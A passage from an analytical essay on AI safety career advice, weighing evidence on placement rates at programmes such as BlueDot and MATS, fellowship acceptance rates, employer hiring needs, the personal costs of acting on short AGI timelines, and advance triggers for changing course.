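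Kidd's shortcut would miss these harms because it counts a plan's effects only in the world the plan is for. Suppose that, in the invented example, entering now was worth −4 and −3 in the two later worlds instead of 4 and 3, because the person's job helped to speed up AI. With a 70% chance of AGI in 2027, entering now would still score 3.5 under the shortcut and rank first. But its total across all the worlds would fall from 4.6 to 2.4, just below the 2.5 for training first.

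## Do fast routes lead to useful work?

Whether someone should enter AI safety now depends heavily on how soon they could do useful work. Kidd doubted that many newcomers could make much difference by 2027, whereas Beard thinks people from many backgrounds can move into the field within three months. Training programmes' figures on where their graduates work are a poor guide for beginners, because the most selective programmes admit people who already have most of the skills they need. Employers' accounts are more informative, and suggest that a few months can be enough for experienced people and for some jobs outside research, but seldom for someone who wants to become a researcher from scratch.

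### What the programmes report

BlueDot Impact says on its home page that "25% of our graduates land impactful roles within six months of completing a course". It does not define an impactful role there or say how many graduates the percentage is based on. Longterm Wiki's *BlueDot Impact* preserves a March 2026 copy of the page with the same figure. BlueDot had more than 6,000 alumni then and more than 10,000 by November, so either the rate held steady during that growth or BlueDot did not update the figure.

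A quarter of BlueDot's 10,000 alumni would be 2,500 people, about as many as its chief executive, Erwan, thinks work full time on making AI go well. BlueDot is very unlikely to have supplied nearly all of them, so it is probably counting a wider range of jobs or a narrower group of graduates. The count might include existing civil servants who moved to a more relevant post. That could be a good result, but it would not show that a beginner has a one in four chance of getting a job in AI safety.

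In 2024 MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programmes, the last of which took place in summer 2023. Of the 72 who replied (a 46% response rate), 78% said they were doing alignment work, with 49% working or interning on alignment or control (methods for limiting the harm an untrustworthy AI could do) and 29% doing alignment research independently. Independent researchers often live on short grants, so at most about half of the respondents had what most people would call a job in the field.

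The response rate implies about 157 alumni. The share doing alignment work could be anywhere from 36%, if only the 56 or so who reported it were doing it, to 90%, if everyone who didn't respond was doing it too. Alumni who have left the field have less reason to answer a survey about it, so the true share was probably below 78%.

When MATS advertised its ninth programme in 2025, it reported that 80% of alumni who had graduated before 2025 were working on AI safety or security, and that 10% had co-founded start-ups in the field that were still active. It did not say how many alumni it had traced. In its advertisement for summer 2026, MATS wrote that about 80% of alumni worked directly in the field. It did not limit this figure to earlier graduates, which matters because recent graduates may still be on a funded extension or looking for work.

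| Figure | People counted | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|
| BlueDot, 25% within six months | Not stated | "Impactful roles", not defined |
| MATS, 78% in 2024 | 72 alumni, 46% of those surveyed | A job or internship in alignment or control (49%), or independent alignment research (29%) |
| MATS, 80% in 2025 | Alumni who graduated before 2025, number not stated | Working on AI safety or security |

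MATS surveyed its alumni again in the third quarter of 2025, and 123 replied. According to an unsigned analysis of the data, successful alumni were more likely to reply, so the results are an upper bound. The analysis gives inconsistent figures for the share of respondents at AI safety organisations. In its table, the share is between 83% and 100% for each recent cohort, but its written summary gives a range of 50% to 80% or more. Neither range is a good basis for estimating a newcomer's chances.

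### What a placement rate leaves out

A programme can have a high placement rate without having helped anyone get a job. Suppose that 80 of 100 fellows work in AI safety a year after a fellowship. If 70 of the 100 applicants who narrowly missed a place also do, the fellowship has raised the number by about 10. A reader who sees only the first figure may credit the fellowship with all 80.

No major programme appears to have published that second figure. In *Do AI safety talent programmes work?*, Thomas-Walters (2026), an evaluation specialist new to AI safety, audited 17 programmes, including BlueDot and MATS. The audit found that none had published a comparison with rejected applicants or any other similar group, and only two gave a response rate for the survey behind their claims. Several had published different figures for the same outcome in different places. Thomas-Walters counted MATS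 among the most transparent.

Programmes that try to estimate their own effect ask participants what difference they made. In the 2024 survey, 78% of respondents told MATS that their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the programme. That figure combines two quite different answers, and people cannot easily know what they would otherwise have done. MATS also found that 30% of alumni would have taken part without a stipend. Thomas-Walters thinks people that motivated would probably have entered the field anyway. That may be true, but their willingness to take part unpaid also suggests that they expected to gain a lot from the programme.

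A new hire also adds little if the employer would otherwise have found someone equally good. Programmes would have to ask employers about this, and Thomas-Walters found no published answer from any of the 17 programmes. One commenter noted that a programme can still save employers the work of finding and testing candidates, though this is a smaller benefit than adding a researcher to the field.

Kidd replied to Thomas-Walters that the main goal of MATS was to get talented people into AI safety as fast as possible, and that they might well have entered the field without it. If AGI is near, bringing someone in a year earlier could matter a great deal. But the published evidence that MATS speeds people up is modest. In the 2024 survey, 10% of alumni said MATS had brought a publication forward by more than six months, and 14% said by one to six months.

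Thomas-Walters proposed a cheap study of past applicants. Programmes already score applicants, and those just above the cut-off are probably very similar to those just below it. Researchers could look up both groups 18 months later, mostly through public profiles, and compare how many work full time on AI safety. Kidd objected to a different suggestion, that MATS choose fellows at random for one round, saying that mentors insist on picking their own and that "every MATS cohort counts" when AGI may be a few years away. Thomas-Walters answered that urgency is a reason to study past applicants instead, since this would not disrupt any programme.

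Most programmes are too small for such a study to give a clear result alone, so they would have to pool their data. A commenter who had worked with ML4Good, which runs short training camps, expected the best three participants in a group of 15 to achieve more than the other 12 combined. A comparison at the cut-off would miss those three. Thomas-Walters replied that the strongest applicants are also the most likely to succeed without help.

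There is some evidence that applicants near the cut-off are alike. In May 2026 another unsigned analysis, of selection data from MATS (2026), compared fellows' applications with the ratings their mentors later gave them. The applications explained between 8% and 34% of the variation in ratings, depending on the cohort. A timed coding test predicted who would be admitted but not who would do well. The analysis could include only people mentors had accepted, which makes applications look less informative than they are. Even so, a narrow rejection is weak evidence that someone would make a poor researcher.

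None of these measures show whether the work reduces risk. In the comments on *AI safety undervalues founders*, a November 2025 post by someone who helps run MATS, one critic said that half the participants at the end of recent programmes could not explain why AI might threaten humanity's survival. The post's author disagreed and said that measures of technical ability, including mentors' ratings, had risen consistently. The MATS analysis shows no clear rise or fall in average ratings, which stayed between 7.2 and 7.5 out of 10 across four cohorts. These ratings also depend on what mentors value, and the critic thought many of them now valued only machine-learning skill. Another commenter thought MATS had replaced mentors who worked on the real problems with others who chose easier, useless ones. People who disagree about which research matters will not agree on how many alumni do useful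 work, even if they accept the same employment figures.

### How many people get in

A fellowship is a fast route only for people who get a place. According to the same post, MATS accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022, its first round with open applications, and 4.3% in summer 2025, or about 7% of those who finished the application. For summer 2026, according to the MATS analysis, about 2,200 people applied and 120 received offers, or 5.5%.

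Other fellowships are as hard to enter. Pivotal, which trains people for research and policy careers, typically accepts about 3% of applicants and puts similar programmes at 1% to 5%. Another programme estimates its own rate at about 3.5% in *Should I Apply to a 3.5% Acceptance-Rate Fellowship?*, and argues that people should weigh the value of a place against the hours an application takes. Someone with a 4% chance at each of ten fellowships would have about a one in three chance of at least one offer if the results were independent, but they are not, because the same weakness can lead to all ten rejections. A strong applicant's chance at each fellowship is much higher than the average rate.

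Rejected applicants often receive the same advice. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants*, updated in September 2026 and written by someone who had received several rejection letters, collects examples from more than 20 organisations. Almost half recommended BlueDot, which many of the recipients had presumably already tried. The post ranks programmes by how much preparation they need, with BlueDot's courses near the bottom, mentored projects and mid-level fellowships in between, and MATS at the top. A beginner aiming for research may therefore spend many months on several programmes before reaching one that employers regard as strong evidence of ability.

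People who finish a fellowship then compete with many others for jobs. Thomas-Walters cites an estimate that research programmes will produce 2,000 to 2,500 graduates in 2026, about as many people as Erwan estimates work in the whole field. *What 3,654 job postings tell us about talent needs in AI* counts the AI safety and security vacancies that appeared on the 80,000 Hours job board over the three years to March 2026, an average of about 1,200 a year at all levels of seniority. The comparison is rough, because some vacancies lead to several hires, many jobs never reach the board, and some fellows return to a degree. But it suggests there are far fewer openings for junior researchers than people trained to fill them.

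There are few published figures on applicants per job. Anecdotally, many openings for generalists attract hundreds of applications, but almost no applicants meet the employer's requirements. If so, a job can be very competitive yet hard to fill, and a newcomer's chances depend mostly on having the particular experience the employer lacks.

### Whom employers wanted in 2024

In winter and spring 2024, yams, Jones and colleagues interviewed 31 senior researchers, leaders of organisations, funders and other specialists for MATS. Each interview lasted between 30 minutes and two hours. *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams*, the resulting paper, sorts researchers into three types.

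Connectors develop new ideas about the problem and use them to decide which experiments are worth running. Paul Christiano and Buck Shlegeris are cited as examples. Iterators run experiments quickly, learn from the results and try again, usually within a line of research that someone else began. Amplifiers include communicators as well as the technically knowledgeable managers whom Kidd thinks the field most neglects. Experienced people often combine these strengths.

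| Type of employer | Who was most wanted |
|---|---|
| Safety teams at leading AI companies | Iterators, then amplifiers |
| Technical organisations with fewer than 10 staff | Iterators, then machine-learning engineers |
| Technical organisations with 10 to 30 staff | Amplifiers, then iterators |
| Funders of independent research | Iterators, then connectors |

Few organisations wanted more connectors, because most small ones exist to pursue their founder's ideas. One interviewee complained that there were plenty of "idea guys" whose ideas were not very good. Yet many MATS applicants hoped to become connectors. The role that most attracted newcomers therefore had the fewest openings. It also took the longest to train for, because people learn to reason about AI safety mainly by doing it with specialists for a long time.

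The three types also differ in how quickly someone from outside the field can become useful. yams and colleagues thought that hiring connectors from other fields was nearly impossible. Iterators from other fields could need six months or more to learn the subject, even though nearly all of them had already proved themselves as engineers or academics. Organisations often succeeded in hiring amplifiers who had little previous contact with AI safety.

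According to the report, people usually need years to learn to contribute meaningfully, and the main phase of MATS then lasted only ten weeks. MATS therefore found it more reliable to choose people who were "90 percent of the way there" than to train fast learners from scratch. This selection is probably the best explanation for the high placement rate. It also means that fellows have often been preparing for much longer than the few months they spend at MATS.

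These interviews were anonymous, which may have made people more candid. They are evidence of what employers thought they needed, but not of how many people of each type employers hired or how well those people did. MATS also had too few interviews with policy organisations to include them in its comparison.

### What changed by late 2025

By late 2025, employers were also short of people to supervise newcomers. John Teichman of MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in the last quarter of the year, and MATS published the results in 2026. Many talented juniors were entering the field, but each senior researcher could mentor only a few before supervision got worse. Organisations therefore looked for people who could work almost alone from the start. More funding would not solve this quickly, because it takes years to become a senior researcher.

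When hiring, employers relied most on their own experience of working with a candidate, or on a recommendation from someone they trusted. A fellowship provides both, which helps explain why it can lead to a job even if it teaches few new skills. But some employers found three months too short to tell whether a fellow could work independently or had done well because of close supervision. Others wanted trials of only four weeks, so they could test four or five times as many people.

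AI is also changing juniors' work. Interviewees still wanted iterators most, but most technical organisations expected connectors to become more valuable within two years, as AI took over more of the routine experiments. They expected to need fewer juniors for technical tasks within two to five years. Senior engineers gained more from AI tools because they noticed badly designed code, while juniors often accepted it and created work for others.

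This weakens the case for a quick technical apprenticeship. Running well-defined experiments is the easiest skill for a newcomer to learn, but employers expect AI to do more of that work. Judgement about which experiments are worth doing will stay valuable for longer, but it takes longer to acquire. Short timelines make a fast route more attractive, while the AI progress behind them makes some of the jobs it leads to less secure.

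MATS describes its findings as a synthesis of impressions and chose the organisations itself. When a reader asked how well the 2024 report's predictions had held up, MATS had not formally checked. The hiring forecasts deserve less weight than the accounts of the current shortage of supervisors, which interviewees could see for themselves.

80,000 Hours' *Survey results* (2025) is more encouraging. Benjamin Todd and Conor Barnes surveyed 38 people who ran leading organisations in the field. Several said a BlueDot course or a fellowship could give enough background in AI for a job outside technical research, if the person was talented or had one to three years' experience in a relevant skill. For policy jobs, one to three years of general policy experience seemed to be plenty. Employers struggled to find chiefs of staff, people with policy experience, Mandarin speakers, and European citizens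 who knew about AI.

The two sets of findings mostly agree when compared by type of job. MATS spoke mainly to technical organisations, whereas 80,000 Hours asked about the whole field and reported technical research as the exception. But 80,000 Hours did not say how many people it meant by "several", and it published the results in a newsletter meant to encourage job hunters. Respondents also described whom they would consider, which is easier than hiring them. The survey supports the claim that a short course can be enough background for some candidates, but it does not estimate how many of them get jobs.

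In BlueDot Impact's *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs*, the employers who wanted people ready to "hit the ground running" said they struggled to find people who could lead work independently and who cared deeply about AI risk. Candidates could prove themselves through years of experience or "a few impressive projects". The second option is open to unusually capable beginners, though such a project may itself take months.

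### Who can move quickly

The fast route is best supported for people with management or operations experience. The 2024 interviews found that amplifiers could come from other fields, the 2025 survey listed chiefs of staff among the hardest people to find, and 80,000 Hours' *Scaling organisations making AI go well* reports that growing organisations struggle to fill senior management and operations posts. Someone who has managed a growing company can learn the basic arguments about AI in weeks, far less time than a new graduate would need to gain ten years of management experience. The case is weaker for junior operations staff because the shortage is mainly of senior people.

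One software engineer found such a job faster than expected. In summer 2023, the engineer left a job at the end of a degree, believing that AI safety was extremely competitive and would take years to enter. About three months later, the engineer had a job organising high-level international events on AI policy. The employer had advertised an internship that required event-planning experience. The engineer saw the advertisement but ignored it until a friend, who ran an AI safety organisation where the engineer volunteered, suggested applying.

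The case shows that three months is possible and that a person can misjudge which jobs are open to them, but not how often this happens. The engineer also had useful contacts and could afford to go without a salary. The work was mostly operations, and knowledge of AI safety mattered mainly in planning the programme and choosing whom to invite. The event went well, but the engineer called the work the hardest job they had ever done and later wished they had insisted on regular mentoring before accepting it.

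A fast route also makes sense for experienced engineers, though three months may be too short to prepare for research. The 2024 estimate of six months or more is probably a better guide for someone who has to learn machine learning. Engineers who already know it could be useful sooner, and they can check the output of AI coding tools better than a beginner can. Some jobs at AI companies may still be closed to outside engineers. Companies told MATS that they mostly use their existing engineering staff to fill jobs that involve building safety methods into their products.

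There is less evidence about fast routes for communicators because the surveys report few details about communications jobs. The case for these routes rests mainly on how well communicators' skills transfer. Employers value the ability to explain AI to people outside the field, and good writers can show their work immediately. The case is similar for policy candidates who have already worked in government. Technically strong candidates without that background often do not understand how officials make decisions, and interviewees told MATS that people learn this more through mentoring and internships than by reading.

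The fast route works least well for students and recent graduates who want to do technical research but have not shown that they can. They face the lowest admission rates and the shortage of mentors, and AI is likely to take over some of the tasks they could learn first. A few will still succeed within months, especially those who can publish an impressive project. The others, whatever they believe about AGI, may need to spend a year or more in a laboratory, in an engineering job or studying for a degree before employers can use them.

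## What the advice costs if AGI arrives later than expected

Skipping a year of training before applying gives someone an extra year of direct work if AGI comes early, but they may lose something if it comes late. Benjamin Todd thinks this loss is small. In *The case for prioritising AI risks*, written for 80,000 Hours, he argues that people who switch to AI now will take part in one of the most important transitions in history if transformative AI emerges within five years. If it doesn't, he says, they will have time to return to their previous path and will have learned about a technology that will still shape the world.

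This argument depends on the old path still being open after five years and on people going back to it. Both are more likely for some people than for others.

### Three people who switch

A mid-career engineer who switches has the least to lose. They keep their qualifications, and Todd says many jobs in the field pay well. Even if an engineer on $150,000 a year took a job at $100,000, five years would cost them a predictable $250,000 before tax. An engineer who stops programming to work in policy or operations has more to lose. Andrej Karpathy, who had not left the profession, said in December 2025 that he had never felt so far behind as a programmer. Someone who returned after five years might have to relearn much of the job.

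A new graduate who skips training risks more. Suppose the graduate can achieve one unit of impact a year without a doctorate and 1.5 with one. The doctorate takes five years, during which the graduate has no impact, and AGI does not arrive during a forty-year career. Training first yields 52.5 units. Working on AI for five years and then training yields 50, only about 5% less. But a graduate who never trains achieves 40 units, about 24% less than one who trains first.

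Graduates who go back to study therefore lose little by switching, but Todd offers no evidence on how many do go back. A 27-year-old with a salary and perhaps a family may find five years on a student's income harder to accept than a 22-year-old would.

The graduate also has to find work in AI safety. *The practical value of flawed models*, a 2025 essay defending people who act on short timelines, considers a talented computer science student who drops out to work on alignment. It concludes that she will be fine because she will be working at a nonprofit in San Francisco. That is plausible if she already has an offer, but a student who drops out first and then applies to fellowships that accept 3% to 5% of applicants could easily end up with neither a degree nor a job.

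When someone leaves another cause to work on AI, much of the loss falls on the people they would have helped. A malaria specialist who returns to global health in 2031 will be too late to help the people who needed treatment in 2027. In the Forum discussion of 80,000 Hours' announcement, Cody Fenwick said that such work is valuable mainly for its direct benefits, and that even halving malaria deaths in a year would not make AGI more likely to be safe. If AGI arrives late, the specialist's years on AI may still have done some good, but that good has to be compared with the lives they could have saved.

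Returning may also be harder if many people leave at once. One commenter feared that if few newcomers entered other causes for several years, the people still there would feel defeated and run short of new ideas. People who return would need up-to-date advice, which 80,000 Hours has mostly stopped producing for other fields. Zachary Robinson, who runs the Centre for Effective Altruism, wanted someone to provide that advice but thought his organisation lacked the staff. He suggested Probably Good, which had just restarted its advice service.

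### Savings, burnout and trust

Some people change their private lives as well as their jobs. *The practical value of flawed models* says that saving less or postponing children for a few years is a fair hedge against transformative AI, and that none of the examples it found would do irreversible damage. But someone who stops saving $10,000 a year between the ages of 25 and 30 will have about $300,000 less at 65, if investments return 5% a year after inflation. Some people who delay having children will no longer be able to have them. Todd's argument supports these choices only if they free up money or time for useful work, because they don't otherwise make AI safer.

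Years of urgency can also exhaust people. In *Consider chilling out in 2028*, posted on the forum LessWrong in mid-2025, Valentine argued that alarm is useful to people trapped in a burning house, who have to act at once, but leaves people whose house is sinking into quicksand over decades just as trapped, and worn out as well. Valentine thought people were especially likely to burn out if nothing they did seemed to reduce the danger. Valentine had also seen frightened people deceive others and justify it by the stakes.

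Valentine relied on personal experience of the community since 2011, which cannot show how common burnout is. Valentine also speculated that some people project early emotional pain onto AI. That claim would be hard to test, but the warning about burnout does not depend on it. Shlegeris had described a milder version of the problem in 2023, when he guessed that a year of feeling rushed had made him less productive.

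80,000 Hours had no written guidance on the strain of AI safety work when it announced its new focus. One reader expected to be fairly good at the work but had decided against it, partly because it would "totally fry my nerves". Arden Koehler replied that this was one reason the organisation did not recommend the work to everyone. Someone who reads only the general advice could miss an important reason to choose another job.

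The advisers also risk losing people's trust. Chana Messinger, then new to the staff, expected that many of them would have to admit embarrassing mistakes if AI progress stalled. Another commenter pointed out that 80,000 Hours would gain credibility if it was right. If AGI arrives in 2038, however, the advisers will need people to listen to them in the mid-2030s. Readers who gave up a doctorate in 2026 because they expected AGI by 2030 may be less willing to listen, even if the advisers only called that date plausible.

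### The charge of overconfidence

The most detailed attack on the forecasts was titotal's *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025). One of its main targets was the assumption that AI's time horizon might grow "superexponentially", with each doubling taking less time than the last. This assumption can make the forecast dates much earlier. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, infinitely many doublings fit into ten times the length of the first. If the first takes six months, AI would be able to handle tasks of any length within five years.

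Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, checked a draft of titotal's critique for errors and released an updated model, but titotal thought it fixed only some of the problems he had raised. Titotal objected most to people basing life decisions on "shoddy toy models", which he said he had seen happen with *AI 2027*. He recommended plans that would hold up under extreme uncertainty about AI and warned against steps that could backfire badly if the forecast was wrong.

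In *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, Zvi Mowshowitz was grateful for the substance of titotal's critique but thought it sometimes required too close a fit between the models and past data. *The practical value of flawed models* accepts most of the technical criticism but argues that people who ignore a flawed forecast still rely on some assumption, often that they should stay in their current job.

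The essay also argues that no career plan in AI governance is likely to suit every AGI arrival date. Someone who expects AGI within a few years might go into state politics or work with the current administration, while someone who expects it in 30 years might build expertise in industry or a federal agency. A compromise between the two plans could work poorly in both cases. The essay concedes that acting on short timelines can seriously damage a career if they prove wrong.

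titotal's objection is strong against anyone who relied on that model alone. But showing that an argument for 2027 is weak does not show that AGI will come in 2040, and METR's evidence of faster progress at Anthropic does not depend on the *AI 2027* model. The reply has a gap too, because it mostly compares acting on the forecast with doing nothing. Many readers are choosing between entering the field now and training for it first, and both are ways of acting.

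80,000 Hours faced a similar complaint about its own evidence when David Mathers objected to its announcement citing the Metaculus forecast for AGI. An AI could meet that question's conditions by passing tests of coding and general knowledge, assembling a complicated model car and imitating a person, without doing a task that lasted days. Niel Bowerman agreed that the question was a mediocre proxy, and said he had included it to show how far forecasts had moved. A footnote in the full strategy document explained this, but staff cut it from the Forum version to save space, so most readers saw the date without the warning.

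Other critics within effective altruism think the movement overestimates both what AI can do and how fast it is improving, and will lose credibility as a result. One cited a survey in which 76% of respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. The same critic read the reports financial analysts use to value AI companies, and found that even the optimistic analysts expected better office software and customer service and did not mention AGI. High share prices are therefore poor evidence that investors expect AGI, and a crash would not by itself show that AGI was far off.

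Defenders often reply that even a modest chance of early AGI justifies the work. Someone who calls AGI "unlikely" may still give it a 10% chance, and defenders think that is enough to justify a field of a few thousand people when the danger is this serious. Critics answer that the survey did not ask for percentages, and that the case for choosing AI safety over other work also depends on how likely other catastrophes are, such as nuclear war. They add that some AI safety work could do harm. For example, a successful campaign to pause AI might only delay medical research if AI was not going to become dangerous.

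The reply is fairly convincing about whether some people should work on AI, but it is much less useful for deciding whether a particular person should skip training. Suppose that, for the same graduate, AGI arrives either in five years, just as the doctorate would have ended, or not during their career. The table shows how many times as valuable a year of work must be in the early case as in the late case for entering now to match training first.

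| Chance of AGI within five years | If the graduate later goes back to train | If the graduate never trains |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4.5 times | 22.5 times |
| 20% | 2 times | 10 times |
| 30% | 1.2 times | 5.8 times |
| 50% | 0.5 times | 2.5 times |

By some estimates in the debate over early AGI, a year of work would be about five times as valuable if AGI came in five years instead of 20. If so, a 10% chance of AGI in five years would barely justify entering now for a graduate who was sure to go back and train. A graduate who would never go back would need a chance of roughly one in three. The example understates the case for entering now, because it ignores what people learn on the job and assumes that AGI never arrives in the late case.

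On the 80,000 Hours podcast in July 2026, Wiblin raised four doubts about whether AGI will arrive soon. METR's November report weakened only the one about a shortage of chips. The other three are about which skills an AI needs to improve itself, whether current methods can teach them, and how far training on checkable tasks helps with messy ones. An AI might need the insight of a superstar researcher, or large numbers of fast but mediocre systems might be enough. An AI could also become a superhuman programmer and still be mediocre at running a small business. METR measured progress on well-defined tasks, so these doubts remain largely open. They affect when people should enter the field more than whether they should work on AI at all. 80,000 Hours ranked AI risk first in 2016, when few of its staff expected AGI soon. If AGI took another twenty years, the organization could keep that ranking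 but would have far less reason to tell students to hurry.

### Whether the advice moved both ways

There is little sign that the advice became more patient in late 2025. If it followed the forecasts, it should have done so, and then become more urgent in 2026. In an article online by October 2025, when scepticism was near its peak, Todd called the next five years crucial and encouraged readers to switch soon. BlueDot introduced its AGI Strategy course in the same half-year.

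In January 2026, 80,000 Hours explained why forecasts had lengthened, but stressed that even long timelines were now short. Wiblin thought two years was clearly not enough to prepare for AGI, and that ten would not be comfortable either. The organisation adopted a later date on its website that month but kept its strategy.

Advice became more urgent as forecasts shortened. By May 2026, 80,000 Hours was pointing readers to Beard's three-month guide, and in November it suggested projects that people could start within a week. In 2023, Wiblin decided against signing a well-known open letter calling for an AI pause, but by July 2026 he thought the benefits of slowing AI were about to outweigh the drawbacks. Jurkovic kept his recommendations when he moved his forecast back by two years, then replaced many of them when AGI seemed close again.

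There were exceptions. In his May interview, Todd told most people to aim for a date somewhat later than the fastest scenario. In the same month, 80,000 Hours used its most cautious date so far, "likely by 2040", while many forecasters were moving theirs earlier. Hilton's review of technical careers, which took a relaxed view of timelines, stayed online.

The uneven response has a reasonable explanation. During 2025, Metaculus users moved their forecast date for AGI a little over two years later. That is a small change relative to a forty-year career, and it still left AGI less than eight years away. An adviser who ignored the lull would also have been less surprised by what followed. In February 2026, 80,000 Hours warned that the mood had probably swung too far towards calm in late 2025 and was now probably swinging too far towards alarm. Advice that changed with every swing would have been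 little use to anyone choosing a degree.

But the same pattern would appear if advisers treated every acceleration as a reason to hurry and every delay as too small to matter. One mild lengthening of timelines is not enough evidence to tell these explanations apart. Unless advisers say beforehand what would change their advice, only a delay of five years or more would show whether they would recommend more patience.

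### Deciding in advance when to change course

In March 2025, 80,000 Hours promised to identify signs that its new strategy was failing. Five days later, a commenter asked when it would do this, whether it would publish the signs for others to criticise, and how likely it thought the change was to be a mistake. On 30 March another commenter, untanglerfish, asked it to commit more firmly by promising to return to its broader focus if AI investment fell below a stated sum, or if models failed to reach a stated benchmark by 2030.

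Staff answered many comments in the discussion, but had not replied to either of these by early April. 80,000 Hours does not appear to have published a trigger since. In July 2026, however, Wiblin said he would think AGI was much closer if shops run by AI began to make a profit and compete with human managers.

untanglerfish left the figures blank, and they would be hard to fill in. Investment could collapse because of high interest rates while research continued, or keep rising after progress had stalled. Benchmarks have a different weakness, because AI can pass a test without being able to do the job it is meant to represent. METR's test has also run out of tasks hard enough to measure the strongest models. A better trigger might combine several measures, such as AI's time horizon, its performance on messy work and the speed of research inside companies, and require all of them to stay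 flat for two years.

Valentine's *Consider chilling out in 2028* instead proposed a date, asking the community to reconsider its focus on catastrophe if the situation in January 2028 felt "basically like it does today". Valentine called this a kind of stop-loss order, an investor's advance instruction to sell a share if its price falls to a certain level. An investor who waits until then to decide may find reasons to hold on. Valentine expected the same of people who worry about AI, who might always feel that AGI was about to arrive. If *AI 2027* proved wrong, they could also claim that its publicity had changed events.

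The first commenter objected that 2028 was too early. This commenter thought most people with reasonably short timelines considered 2032 to 2037 the most likely period, so they would learn little from an uneventful 2028. Another predicted that both sides would think 2028 had proved them right. A third thought the date would still be a fair test for people whose fears came from widely shared scenarios such as *AI 2027*.

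Valentine admitted to having no precise definition of "basically like today", which a stop-loss order needs. If the phrase refers to AI capabilities, the condition will almost certainly not be met, because AI is already far more capable than it was in mid-2025. If it means that people feel as alarmed as before and no catastrophe has happened, the condition could easily be met even in a year when AI progress was faster than ever.

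The first reply suggested watching for the point at which AI companies already use most of the available chips and can no longer grow simply by spending more. After that, they would have to wait for new factories or better algorithms. 80,000 Hours expects such limits between about 2028 and 2032. Reaching that point would be a better trigger than a date, because it is tied to a reason for progress to slow and outsiders can partly track it through chip production and company spending. The trigger would still need a second condition, that AI had not by then taken over enough of the research to keep up the pace without more chips.

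People can decide in advance what would make them reconsider a career change, without waiting for advisers to tell them. A student might ask a university to defer a doctoral place for a year instead of turning it down, and decide now which results would make them take it up. An engineer might set a date to review the move and decide to go back if their savings fall below a certain level. The case for switching early depends on people being willing to return, and such plans would make a return more likely.
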